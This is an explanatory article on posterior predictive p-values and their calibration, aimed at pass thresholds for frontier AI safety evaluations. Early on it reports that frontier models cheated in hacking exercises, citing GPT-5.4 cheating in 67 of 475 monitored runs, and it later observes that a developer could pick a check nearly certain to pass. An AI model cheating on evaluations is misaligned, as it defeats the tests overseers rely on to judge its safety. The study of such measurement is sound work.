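# Calibrating posterior predictive p-values for use as pass thresholds in frontier AI safety evaluations

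## What is a posterior predictive p-value?

A posterior predictive p-value (ppp) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how surprising a set of data is under a Bayesian statistical model fitted to the same data. Statisticians compute it by simulating new data sets from the fitted statistical model and finding the fraction that fit the model at least as badly as the real data do. A ppp near 0 means that the simulated data almost never fit as badly as the real data, which is a reason to distrust the statistical model. This general method applies to safety evaluation results for frontier AI systems, the most capable AI models and agents of their time.

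### The AI system and the statistical model

In a safety evaluation, testers run an AI system many times in a setting where it might do something harmful, and a human or automated judge labels each run harmful or not. They repeat the runs because AI systems generate their output partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark 10,000 times to five AI systems with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

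For each request, Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that the judge will label an answer harmful. This is an example of a harm rate, which is the probability that a run of the AI system in a given setting ends in the harmful outcome testers are looking for. Evaluations of agents, which act over many steps, produce data of the same form. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an automated monitor that reads each full run of a hacking exercise and labels it as cheating or not. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases.

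The statistical model contains the assumptions needed to infer the harm rate from a list of labels. A common choice is to treat each run as a Bernoulli trial, with the same fixed probability of being labelled "harmful". In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with this model for pass/fail evaluation results. They then add layers because repeated runs are grouped within test items, and items within subject areas.

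The AI system produces the labels, and the statistical model describes how it produces them. A posterior predictive p-value assesses only that description, so neither a good fit nor a poor one shows whether the system is dangerous. For example, a simple statistical model can describe a dangerous system's behaviour very well.

A Bayesian statistical model also includes a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameter θ (here the harm rate) that expresses what the analyst finds plausible before seeing any results. Bayes's theorem gives the posterior, the distribution over θ after seeing the results. It multiplies the prior at each value of θ by the probability of the observed results at that value, then rescales the product so that the total probability is one. If the prior is uniform, meaning that every harm rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, then h harmful runs out of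 n give a Beta(h + 1, n − h + 1) posterior, whose mean is (h + 1)/(n + 2). For GPT-5.4's 67 cheating runs out of 475, this posterior has a mean of 14.3% and a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

That small standard deviation depends on the assumption that every run has the same cheating rate. If the rate differs from task to task, the posterior can be narrow but misleading, which is why analysts check statistical models.

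### Ordinary p-values and the 5% cut-off

To calculate an ordinary, non-Bayesian p-value, an analyst picks a hypothesis and a statistic T, a number computed from the data that grows as the data depart from the hypothesis in the way the analyst wants to detect. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, that a new data set would give a T at least as large as the observed one.

Suppose the hypothesis is that an AI system has a harm rate of exactly 1%, and testers see 10 harmful runs in 1,000. If T is the number of harmful runs, the p-value is the probability of seeing 10 or more at that rate, which is about 0.54. Ten harmful runs are therefore unsurprising under the hypothesis, while 20 would give a p-value below 0.01.

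Ordinary p-values have a property that makes them easy to interpret: when the hypothesis is true, they follow a uniform distribution, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The reason is short. A data set has a p-value of 0.05 or less exactly when its T falls among the largest 5% of the values that the hypothesis generates. If the hypothesis is true, the real data come from that same distribution, and they land in its top 5% with probability 5%. Nothing in the argument depends on the figure of 5%, so for any α between 0 and 1,

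Pr(p ≤ α) = α.

Cademartori (2023), in *Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees*, uses this fact under its textbook name, the probability integral transform. It is exact if T is continuous, but only approximate for counts, which are whole numbers. For example, at a harm rate of 1% and 1,000 runs, the p-value first drops below 0.05 at 16 harmful runs, and 16 or more occur slightly less than 5% of the time.

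The 5% cut-off relies on p-values being uniformly distributed when the hypothesis is true. An analyst who rejects the hypothesis whenever p is below 0.05 will then reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time, and so knows the false-alarm rate in advance. If the p-values followed some other distribution, the same rule might give false alarms 1% of the time, or never.

The calculation above assumed a harm rate of exactly 1%, but testers do not know the true rate, and the p-value depends heavily on it. For the same 10 harmful runs, the p-value is about 0.03 if the true rate is 0.5% and above 0.99 if it is 2%. This problem does not arise when T is pivotal, meaning that its distribution is the same whatever the parameter, but the number of harmful runs is not pivotal.

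### Averaging over what is unknown

A posterior predictive p-value averages the ordinary p-value over the posterior, so harm rates that the data make more plausible count for more. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, trace this kind of assessment to Irwin Guttman in 1967. Donald Rubin applied it in 1981 and gave it a formal Bayesian definition in 1984, in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. Rubin argued there that a Bayesian's work doesn't end with choosing one statistical model and applying Bayes's theorem to it, because applied statisticians also need frequency calculations. George Box had proposed the prior predictive p-value in 1980, which draws the parameters from the prior instead of the posterior.

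Andrew Gelman came to the idea as Rubin's student. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he recalls that he needed a comparison distribution for a chi-squared statistic (a standard sum of squared errors) and got one by averaging over the posterior. Several journals rejected the resulting paper, written with Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern, before *Statistica Sinica* published it in 1996.

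Its opening example shows why the classical method was not enough. A brain scanner sorts gamma-ray counts into 22,464 bins, and a statistical model reconstructs an image from them under the constraint that no part of the image can be negative. The chi-squared misfit was about 30,000. A correct model's misfit would almost never exceed 23,000, so this model was clearly wrong. A misfit of 20,000 from an improved model would be harder to judge. Fitting a whole image to the data lowers the expected misfit by an unknown amount, so 20,000 might still be too high, and classical theory gives no distribution to compare it with.

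Gelman and colleagues also widened the definition. Rubin's version used a statistic T(y) that depends on the data y alone. Theirs uses a discrepancy D(y, θ), which may depend on the parameters too, so that it can measure the distance between the data and the statistical model itself and not only the distance to the best-fitting version of it. Their definition is

ppp = Pr(D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y_obs, θ) | data).

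Here y_obs is the observed data, and y_rep is the replicated data that testers would get if they repeated the evaluation with the same number of runs and the same unknown harm rate. The bar followed by "data" means that θ is drawn from the posterior. When D does not involve θ, the formula reduces to Rubin's, the posterior average of the ordinary p-value.

Calculating a posterior predictive p-value exactly is rarely practical, but estimating it by simulation is easy, because a Bayesian analysis usually produces many random draws from the posterior anyway.

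1. Draw a value θ_j from the posterior.
2. Simulate a replicated data set from the statistical model with its parameter set to θ_j, using the same number of runs as the real evaluation.
3. Compute the discrepancy twice with that same θ_j, once for the replicated data and once for the observed data.
4. Repeat many times. The ppp is the share of repetitions in which the replicated discrepancy is at least as large as the observed one.

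If the pairs of discrepancies are plotted against each other, the ppp is the share of points on or above the diagonal. The same replicated data can be used for any number of discrepancies, but the number of repetitions matters. A well-known textbook tested Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light for asymmetry and reported a ppp of 0.26 from 200 simulations. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) reports 0.208 from a million simulations of the same test.

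A check consists of a discrepancy and the procedure that turns it into a p-value. Passing a check provides only limited support for a statistical model. Rubin, in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, describes posterior predictive checks as assessing whether a statistical model can generate data that look like the observed data, and stresses that "can" does not mean "must". Many different statistical models may be able to generate such data.

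### One evaluation, two checks

Suppose testers write 20 families of prompts, each built around a different kind of harmful request, and run an AI system 50 times on each family. Of the 1,000 runs, 10 end in harm, and all 10 belong to one family.

An analyst fits the simplest statistical model, in which all 1,000 runs share one harm rate with a uniform prior. The uniform prior keeps the arithmetic short, but Luettgau and colleagues consider it hard to defend in many real evaluations, since testers usually know something about how an AI system will perform. The posterior is Beta(11, 991), which has a mean harm rate of 1.1% and a 95% credible interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

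The discrepancy here is the total number of harmful runs. For each replication of the evaluation, the analyst draws a harm rate from the posterior and simulates 1,000 runs at that rate. The replicated totals average about 11, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and 59% of them are at least the observed total of 10. The ppp is therefore about 0.59, and the statistical model looks fine by this check.

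If the test statistic is instead the largest count in any single family, its observed value is 10. In the replicated data, the harmful runs scatter over all 20 families, averaging about half a run per family, and the largest count is usually two or three. The chance that a given family reaches 10 is about 3 in a billion, so with 20 families the ppp is about 6 in 100 million. An analyst who estimated this with a few thousand repetitions would get an estimate of zero.

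The same data and statistical model therefore give one ppp that suggests no problem and another that rules the statistical model out. The difference matters for safety because 20% of runs in the affected family ended in harm, while the fitted statistical model puts the rate at about 1% in every family. Anyone who relied on that figure would underestimate the risk from that kind of request by a factor of nearly twenty.

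The total fails as a discrepancy because the analyst has already used it to fit the statistical model. The model's only parameter is the overall harm rate, and its posterior is centered near the rate implied by the total, so replicated totals are close to the observed total almost regardless of its value. If 100 runs had ended in harm instead of 10, the ppp for the total would still have been about 0.53.

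*Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the manual for the widely used Bayesian software Stan, contains a closely parallel example. It fits a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, to data that vary far more than that distribution allows. The ppp for the mean is 0.49, and the ppp for the standard deviation is zero. The manual recommends choosing statistics that test something other than the fit of a parameter. For the 1,000 runs, that means looking at how harm is distributed over the families.

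The clustering in this example is extreme, but harm rates and success rates also vary widely within real evaluations. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the AI system, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* notes that test prompts are often not independent of one another, although standard analyses assume they are. Luettgau and colleagues found that on most tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, the AI systems either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model handles this pattern badly, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. The same change would suit the 20 prompt families. They also list posterior predictive checks among the quality controls for a fitted statistical model, but do not work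 through one.

A ppp of 6 in 100 million is easy to interpret, but most results are less clear. Values such as 0.20 or 0.08 are harder to interpret because ppp values are generally not uniform when the statistical model is correct. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that they tend to concentrate near one half. An analyst who rejects below 0.05 therefore does not know the false-alarm rate. Hjort and colleagues proposed calibrating each ppp against the ppp values from simulated data sets. The calibrated value is uniform when the model is correct, so rejecting below 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

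AI safety evaluators could also set a pass threshold in advance, such as 0.05, and count an evaluation as passed only if its calibrated ppp is at least that high. This rule would be easy to state and automate, and evaluators could seemingly apply the same threshold to different AI systems. It would also base a decision about an AI system on how well a statistical model fits the data.

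## Why do these values cluster near one half, and is that a fault?

Posterior predictive p-values tend to land near one half because the analyst uses the same data twice, first to fit the posterior and then to compare with replications simulated from that posterior. If the data were unusual, the posterior has already shifted toward them, so the replications are unusual in the same way.

The total number of harmful runs in the example with 20 prompt families is an extreme case. Under the uniform prior for the shared harm rate, every total from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Yet the ppp for the total lies between 0.50 and 0.59 for every total from 10 to 1,000, and is higher for smaller totals. An analyst who rejects below 0.05 will therefore never reject, whatever the total. In *P Values for Composite Null Models*, Bayarri and Berger (2000) call the ppp's results for the same kind of data "completely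 useless".

Another of their examples, taken from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, shows how using the data twice can hide a gross error. The statistical model treats the data as normal with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation, and the test statistic is the distance of the sample mean from zero. If the true mean is far from zero, the statistical model can fit the large values only with a large standard deviation. The replicated means then spread so widely that the observed one looks ordinary. With four observations, the ppp never falls below 0.12, however far the sample mean is from zero.

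### A case with an exact formula

Hjort and colleagues worked out the ppp exactly for one simple statistical model. The data y₁, …, yₙ are independent and normal, with an unknown mean θ and a known standard deviation σ. The prior for θ is normal with mean θ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The discrepancy is

D(y, θ) = n(ȳ − θ)²/σ²,

where ȳ is the sample mean. This is the squared distance between the sample mean and θ, measured in standard errors.

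The posterior is a compromise between the prior and the data. The data receive the weight

ρ = nσ₀² / (nσ₀² + σ²),

which is close to 1 when there are many data or the prior is vague, and close to 0 when the prior is sharp. The posterior for θ is normal with mean (1 − ρ)θ₀ + ρȳ and variance ρσ²/n.

The ppp compares two discrepancies. For replicated data, the sample mean is normal around θ with variance σ²/n, so D(y_rep, θ) is simply N², where N is a standard normal variable. For the observed data, ȳ is fixed and θ varies over the posterior. Writing θ as its posterior mean plus √ρ·(σ/√n)·N₀, where N₀ is a second, independent standard normal variable, and substituting this into D gives

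D(y_obs, θ) = (√ρ·N₀ − (1 − ρ)z)², with z = √n(ȳ − θ₀)/σ.

Here z is the distance between the sample mean and the prior mean in standard errors. It follows that

ppp = Pr( N² ≥ (√ρ·N₀ − (1 − ρ)z)² ).

The data enter this formula only through z, which is multiplied by 1 − ρ. As the sample grows or the prior flattens, ρ approaches 1 and the term with z vanishes. The ppp then approaches the probability that one squared standard normal variable exceeds another, which is one half whatever the data. For a fixed prior, the gap between the ppp and one half shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

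If the prior is very sharp, ρ approaches 0 and the formula becomes Pr(N² ≥ z²). This is the ordinary two-sided p-value for the hypothesis θ = θ₀, and it is uniform when the hypothesis is true. The clustering therefore appears as the posterior comes to depend more on the data and less on the prior.

Between these extremes, the maximum ppp is (2/π)·arctan(1/√ρ), which is below 1. The ppp reaches this maximum when the sample mean equals the prior mean (z = 0). The table applies the formula to ten measurements with σ = 1 and three priors. Its last two columns express the distance between the sample mean and the prior mean in standard deviations of the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of data sets produced by drawing θ from the prior and then data from the statistical model.

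| Prior standard deviation σ₀ | Largest possible ppp | ppp when the sample mean is 2 standard deviations away | Standard deviations needed for a ppp of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.46 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0.501 | 0.498 | 44 |

A prior with a standard deviation of 1 carries as much information here as one extra measurement, so it is not especially vague. Even so, a ppp of 0.05 requires a sample mean almost nine standard deviations from its expected value. If the prior and the statistical model are both right, that happens less than once in 10¹⁸ data sets. An analyst who chose 0.05 to get a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore get a rate of zero for practical purposes.

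The same thing happens in much more general statistical models. Hjort and colleagues consider discrepancies built from √n(θ̂ − θ), where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. In a large replicated data set, this quantity is approximately normal with mean zero. For the observed data, θ̂ is fixed and θ varies over the posterior, and the quantity has approximately the same normal distribution by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The ppp is then approximately the probability that one of two independent draws from the same distribution exceeds the other, which is one half. If the data come from the statistical model, the ppp converges to this value as n grows.

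This argument covers discrepancies that measure the distance between an estimate and the parameter it estimates. Other discrepancies can behave differently. Hjort and colleagues also consider one that compares the whole observed distribution with a fitted normal distribution. If the real distribution isn't normal, its ppp goes to zero as data accumulate. The largest count in any prompt family behaves similarly when the statistical model has only one harm rate, because fitting that rate does nothing to match the spread of harm between families.

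### What holds for every posterior predictive p-value

Meng proved in 1994 that part of this pattern is universal. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson (2015), in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order*, set out his argument and extend it. Suppose that θ really comes from the prior and the data really come from the statistical model. Someone who knew θ could compute an ordinary p-value,

Q = Pr( D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y_obs, θ) | θ, y_obs ),

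and Q would be uniform, provided that D is continuous. The analyst doesn't know θ and averages Q over the posterior instead, so

ppp = E(Q | y_obs).

Averaging pulls values in from the extremes. The precise statement uses convex functions, whose graphs curve upward or are straight, so that they give extra weight to extreme values. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Applied here, it gives

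E[h(ppp)] ≤ E[h(U)] for every convex function h,

where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Statisticians describe this relation by saying that the ppp is less variable than U in the convex order. Meng's results follow from particular choices of h.

- Both h(x) = x and h(x) = −x are convex, so the mean of the ppp is exactly one half.
- With h(x) = (x − ½)², the variance of the ppp is at most 1/12, the variance of a uniform variable.
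- Take h(x) to be 2α − x when x is below 2α, and zero otherwise, for some α up to one half. For a uniform variable, the mean of h is 2α². Whenever the ppp is α or less, h is at least α, so α·Pr(ppp ≤ α) ≤ 2α². Dividing by α gives Pr(ppp ≤ α) ≤ 2α.

The last result means that rejecting below 0.05 can produce false alarms up to 10% of the time, even though the normal example produces almost none. This is possible because a distribution can be less spread out than the uniform one overall and still have more probability than the uniform below a particular low value.

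Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson give an example in which this happens. A particle moves along a straight track of length 0.9 and then around a loop of length 0.1, clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. The discrepancy is the total distance it travels, which is uniform between 0 and 1. An observer sees where the particle stops but not which way it went around the loop. If it stops on the loop, the posterior predictive p-value is the average of the ordinary p-values for the two possible distances, which is always exactly 0.05. The particle stops on the loop 10% of the time, so an analyst who rejects at 0.05 or below has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

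The false alarm rate can exceed its nominal level when different data are extreme under different parameter values and the observed data don't identify the right value. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson encountered this problem in computer security when trying to flag unusual network traffic without knowing which application had produced it. A port number that is rare for one application may be common for another. A safety evaluation could have the same structure if its statistical model included several unobserved types of run.

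They also prove a converse to Meng's theorem: for every distribution that is less variable than uniform in the convex order, some combination of prior, statistical model and discrepancy produces a ppp with that distribution. No general bound can therefore be tighter than 2α. A ppp can also be concentrated arbitrarily tightly around one half. Doubling every ppp would guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α, even for counts, where D is not continuous. However, in the common case where the values cluster, the check is already insensitive and doubling would make it less sensitive still.

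A ppp is uniform when averaging over θ changes nothing. This happens when the test statistic is ancillary, meaning that it depends on the data alone and has the same distribution for every parameter value. The skewness of a normal sample, which measures its asymmetry, is ancillary because shifting or stretching the sample does not change it. In the example with four observations, dividing the sample mean by the sample standard deviation makes the statistic ancillary, so the ppp is uniform. A ppp is also close to uniform when the prior fixes θ almost exactly.

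A ppp can cluster near one half even when the discrepancy has the same distribution for every θ. In the exact formula above, D(y, θ) is always the square of a standard normal variable, but the ppp still clusters because D involves θ itself and the posterior for θ depends on the data. Hjort and colleagues derive from Meng's theorem that a ppp is uniform only if the ordinary p-value is constant over the posterior for almost every data set. Few discrepancies of practical interest meet this condition.

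### Problems that the check misses

Hjort and colleagues collect several warnings from applied work. Dipak Dey and colleagues complained in 1998 that the ppp failed to identify inadequate statistical models in a series of regressions. Sandip Sinharay and Hal Stern found in 2003 that the values clustered too tightly around one half to give clear signals in hierarchical models, in which each group has its own parameter drawn from a shared distribution. Hjort and colleagues also report that Bayarri and Berger found a ppp of 0.409 when the data clashed seriously with the statistical model.

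In *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) simulated five groups of eight observations. The true means of four groups came from a normal distribution centered on 1, and the fifth came from one centered on 5. The sample means were 1.56, 0.64, 1.98, 0.01 and 6.96. They fitted a statistical model in which all five group means come from one normal distribution, and used the largest sample mean as the test statistic. The ppp was 0.41, although the fifth group was plainly different. The partial posterior predictive p-value, which Bayarri and Berger had designed to avoid using the data twice, was 0.01. In a second data set, whose group means came from a skewed distribution, the two values were 0.38 and 0.01.

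The ppp does not detect the outlying group because the hierarchical model gives that group its own mean. The posterior for this mean moves close to 6.96, and the replicated data for the group center there too, so the largest replicated mean is about as large as the largest observed one.

This can easily happen in a safety evaluation. In the example with 20 prompt families, where one family produced all 10 harmful runs, a model with a single shared harm rate gave the largest family count a ppp close to zero. If the analyst then gives each family its own harm rate with a uniform prior, the posterior mean for the affected family rises to about 21%, its replicated counts average about 10.6, and the ppp for the largest count becomes about 0.58.

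This is right in one respect, because the new statistical model does describe the affected family well. But the value of 0.58 is no reassurance about families that the testers didn't write. If another kind of request also triggers harm in a fifth of runs, this check would not reveal it. Bayarri and Castellanos accordingly treat a small ppp as safe evidence that the data and the statistical model are incompatible, but warn that a value such as 0.4 does not always mean that they are compatible.

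### Gelman's defense

Andrew Gelman accepts that the values are not uniform but denies that this is a fault in general. He treats a ppp as a probability about future data. If it is 0.4, an analyst who believes the statistical model should expect a new data set to have a larger discrepancy 40% of the time. That probability is as well calibrated as any other derived from the statistical model. Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values whose distributions are far from uniform*, uses "u-value" for a number that is uniformly distributed when the statistical model is correct, and argues that a p-value need not be one.

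Gelman's first example is meant to show a ppp that rightly stays near one half. A single observation y is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1, the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and the test statistic is y itself. Suppose y is 500, which is five standard deviations from the prior mean. A p-value recalibrated to be uniform would be about 3 in 10 million, but the ppp is 0.486. The posterior is centered at 499.95 with a standard deviation of about 1, which is a sensible conclusion from the observation. Changing the prior's standard deviation to anywhere between 50 and 5,000 makes almost no difference to the posterior or the ppp, but it changes the recalibrated value greatly. Gelman does not want a measure of fit to depend heavily on a part of the statistical model that barely affects its conclusions.

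In his second example, the clustering does harm. An analyst plans to test 1,000 observations for skewness, but 990 of them are missing. The statistical model fills in the missing values, and the analyst computes the skewness of the completed data set. Because 99% of the completed data come from the statistical model, the data set looks like the model's replications almost by definition. The ppp stays near one half even if the ten real observations are badly skewed. A recalibrated value would work, because calibration allows for the noise that the imputed values add. Gelman concludes that the choice depends on the application, and advises against discrepancies that rely heavily on imputed information.

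Both examples reflect Gelman's view that checks are for finding systematic differences between the data and the fitted predictions, in order to improve the statistical model. He assumes that every statistical model he uses is false and that enough data would prove it, so he has no interest in how often a check rejects a true statistical model, or in maximizing how often it rejects a false one. If a false statistical model predicts an aspect of the data well, he does not want the check to reject it. When a reader of his blog asked whether a high p-value indicates good fit, he replied in *Understanding posterior p-values* (2013) that fit depends on the question being asked.

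### The case for a known error rate

Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist, objected to nearly every step of this defense in an exchange that Gelman published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Greenland mainly demands that a test reject a true hypothesis no more often than its stated rate, and he argues that it doesn't matter whether the ppp is also a valid posterior probability. He compares the ppp to a classifier that looks more accurate than it is because its developers tested it on the data they used to build it. Gelman replied that the ppp conditions on the data exactly once, like any Bayesian probability. Greenland answered that the data plainly appear on both sides of the conditioning bar in the definition, so the ppp needs recalibration. The two descriptions are compatible, and the disagreement over the phrase "double use" does not affect any of the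 results above.

They differ more over the observation of 500. Greenland regards it as direct evidence that something is badly wrong, perhaps because someone recorded the data in the wrong units or faked them. In that case the posterior centered at 499.95 is worthless, however well it matches the observation. Gelman's claim that the posterior is fine depends on trusting the part of the model that links θ to the data. Greenland would rather report the contradiction than combine the data with a prior that the data have discredited.

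Gelman answered that different kinds of replication suit different purposes. In a hierarchical model, an analyst can simulate new data for the existing groups, new groups from the same population, or an entirely new population drawn from the prior. A model can predict well for existing groups and badly for new ones. The usual ppp tests predictions for existing groups, whereas Greenland's preferred check tests predictions for a new population drawn from the prior. As a compromise, Greenland proposed that analysts always report a recalibrated value or a check of the prior beside the ppp. Gelman agreed that looking at several kinds of replication is a good idea but would not make it a rule.

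Other statisticians want uniform values mainly because they are easier to interpret. Bayarri and Berger argue that a statistical measure is of little use unless it means the same thing in different problems. In most problems no p-value can be exactly uniform at every parameter value, so they also consider weaker standards, such as uniformity on average over the prior. A companion paper by Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, studies whether various p-values become uniform in large samples. Hjort and colleagues argue that a ppp has no clear meaning until the analyst knows how often such values occur. A ppp of 0.28 may be extremely surprising in one problem and unremarkable in another. They found, for example, that in a regression on speed skating results, 90% of the ppp values from a correct model would lie between 0.404 and 0.563.

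### Kruschke's alternative

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, rejects the p-value, whether calibrated or not. He simulated 50 data points from a curve with occasional outliers and fitted a straight line with normal noise. The upward curve was visible in a plot. His test statistic for the curve added the errors at the two ends of the line and subtracted the two errors in the middle. The ppp was 0.116, so the straight line would pass a conventional cut-off. He then fitted an expanded statistical model with a parameter for curvature and another for outliers. The 95% interval for the curvature ran from 0.201 to 0.258, far from zero.

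Next, Kruschke checked the expanded statistical model, which had the same form as the one that generated the data. He looked for an odd pattern in the remaining errors, defined a statistic to match it, and got a ppp of 0.032. A 0.05 cut-off would have rejected a correct statistical model. He concludes that an analyst can keep defining statistics until one gives the desired answer. Someone who suspects a particular defect should add it to the statistical model as a parameter and estimate its size.

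Both of Kruschke's results come more from his choice of statistic than from clustering. The first statistic uses only four of the 50 points, and he chose the second after looking at the data. Choosing the statistic in advance would have prevented the second error, but calibration would not. His positive advice is sound when the analyst knows what to look for, and Bayarri and Berger agree that a p-value is the wrong tool when there is a clearly formulated alternative. For the 20 prompt families, estimating a harm rate for each is more useful than any p-value because it shows which family is dangerous and by how much. However, an expanded statistical model can only account for defects that someone has thought of, and checks can help find the others.

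### Which purpose a pass threshold serves

Evaluators would apply a pass threshold to many evaluations without fresh judgment each time, so the threshold is only as meaningful as its error rates. Gelman told Greenland that in hundreds of applied problems he had never needed a test with a fixed 5% rate of false rejection. Evaluators who adopt a threshold of 0.05 do need such a test, or at least need to know the false rejection rate that their threshold gives. In this respect, their purpose is much closer to that of Greenland and of Hjort and colleagues than to Gelman's.

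The uncalibrated ppp is a poor basis for a pass threshold because its errors usually favor passing. If values cluster near one half, almost every evaluation passes, including those whose statistical model is seriously wrong. For discrepancies that compare an estimate with its parameter, running more tests makes the problem worse, because the ppp moves closer to one half as data accumulate. A developer could choose such a discrepancy and be nearly certain to pass.

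A known false-alarm rate solves only part of this problem. It limits how often evaluators reject a correct statistical model, but accepting a wrong one is usually worse for safety. How often that happens depends on the power of the check, which depends on the discrepancy and on how the statistical model is wrong.

Gelman's first example is also still a problem for calibrated thresholds. Suppose testers expect a harm rate of about 10% and use a Beta(1, 9) prior, but 600 of 1,000 runs end in harm. The posterior mean is 59.5%, close to the observed 60%, and the ppp for the total is about 0.42. Under the prior, a total of 600 or more has a probability of about 3 in 10,000, so a calibrated value would be far below 0.05. If the labels are correct, the fitted statistical model estimates the harm rate well, and failing it would penalize it for the testers' expectations. If the automated judge has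 malfunctioned, the low value is a useful warning, as Greenland would expect. The calibrated value is low in both cases, so someone has to examine the runs to tell which has occurred.

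## How does double simulation make the values uniform?

Double simulation replaces a ppp with its rank among the ppp values that would occur if the statistical model were correct. Hjort and colleagues suppose that the prior and the rest of the statistical model are exactly right, so that a data set Y comes from the prior predictive distribution. Every such data set has a ppp of its own, and the function G gives the distribution of these values:

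G(u) = Pr(ppp(Y) ≤ u).

The calibrated ppp, or cppp, is the value of G at the observed ppp:

cppp(y_obs) = G(ppp(y_obs)) = Pr(ppp(Y) ≤ ppp(y_obs)).

A cppp of 0.02 means that only 2% of data sets from the prior predictive distribution have a ppp as low as the observed one. Hjort and colleagues regard the ppp as "nothing but a test statistic", which an analyst has to compare with its own distribution before drawing any conclusion.

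### Proof of uniformity

The proof follows the argument for ordinary p-values, with the ppp in the role of the statistic T. Suppose that G is continuous, so that no single ppp value has a positive probability. Pick any α between 0 and 1, and let u_α be the largest value at which G equals α. Because G never decreases, cppp(Y) is at most α exactly when ppp(Y) is at most u_α. Therefore

Pr(cppp(Y) ≤ α) = Pr(ppp(Y) ≤ u_α) = G(u_α) = α.

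The calibrated values are uniform whatever the shape of G, even if the ppp values cluster around one half or never exceed a maximum well below 1. The proof assumes that the data come from the prior predictive distribution, so the guarantee depends on the prior. Analysts can calibrate against other reference distributions, but doing so changes the guarantee.

Setting α to the observed ppp in Meng's bound, Pr(ppp ≤ α) ≤ 2α, shows that the cppp is never more than twice the ppp. Any ppp below 0.025 therefore has a cppp below 0.05, whatever the statistical model and discrepancy, and the analyst can reject without calibrating. In the example with 20 prompt families and one shared harm rate, the ppp for the largest family count was about 6 in 100 million, so its cppp is at most about 12 in 100 million.

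### Ties in discrete data

Safety evaluations usually produce counts, so the ppp can take only a limited number of values and G rises in steps. The cppp can take only the values at the tops of these steps. The false-alarm rate at a cut-off of α equals α if α is one of these values, and is lower otherwise.

The loss can be serious in a small evaluation. Suppose testers run an AI system ten times, fit one harm rate with a uniform prior, and use the total number of harmful runs as the discrepancy. The eleven possible totals are equally likely under the prior. The ppp falls as the total rises, from 1 for no harmful runs to 0.52 for ten. Ten harmful runs therefore give the lowest possible cppp, 1/11 (about 0.09), so a cut-off of 0.05 never rejects.

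With 1,000 runs, the steps are much finer. If h runs are harmful, the cppp is (1,001 − h)/1,001, so the 0.05 cut-off rejects when 951 or more runs are harmful. The false-alarm rate is 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

*Randomized Predictive P-values* (2017) restores exact uniformity for discrete observations by adding a random fraction of the probability of the observed value. The same method would work for the cppp. In the ten-run evaluation, a result of ten harmful runs would receive a random value between 0 and 1/11. The 0.05 cut-off would reject that result about 55% of the time, making the overall false-alarm rate exactly 5%. But two evaluators with identical results could reach opposite decisions, which would be hard to defend in a published pass threshold.

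### The algorithm

Few statistical models have a formula for G, so analysts estimate it. They choose B, the number of simulated data sets, and A, the number of posterior draws for each data set.

1. Compute the ppp of the observed data from A posterior draws.
2. Draw a parameter value θ_k from the prior, and simulate a complete data set y_k from the statistical model with that value. It should have the same size and structure as the real data.
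3. Fit the statistical model to y_k as if it were the real data. Take A draws from the new posterior, simulate a replicated data set from each, and compute ppp(y_k).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B simulated ppp values. The cppp is the share of them that are at or below the observed ppp.

For the evaluation with 20 prompt families, step 2 would create an artificial evaluation with 50 runs in each family. The statistical model generates all the artificial results, so the testers do not run the AI system again. The method is called double simulation because step 3 repeats a whole simulation for every simulated data set. It can be slow because it requires B new posteriors and A × B replicated data sets.

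A ranking argument also shows why the result is uniform, and it holds for any B. If the observed data come from the prior predictive distribution, the observed ppp and the B simulated ones are B + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Apart from ties, the observed value is equally likely to have any rank among them, so an estimated cppp is uniform over a grid of fractions. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* describes the same discrete uniformity for other values estimated from a finite number of draws. To keep the false-alarm rate from slightly exceeding α, the analyst can add one to both the count and B, which treats the observed data set as one of the simulated ones.

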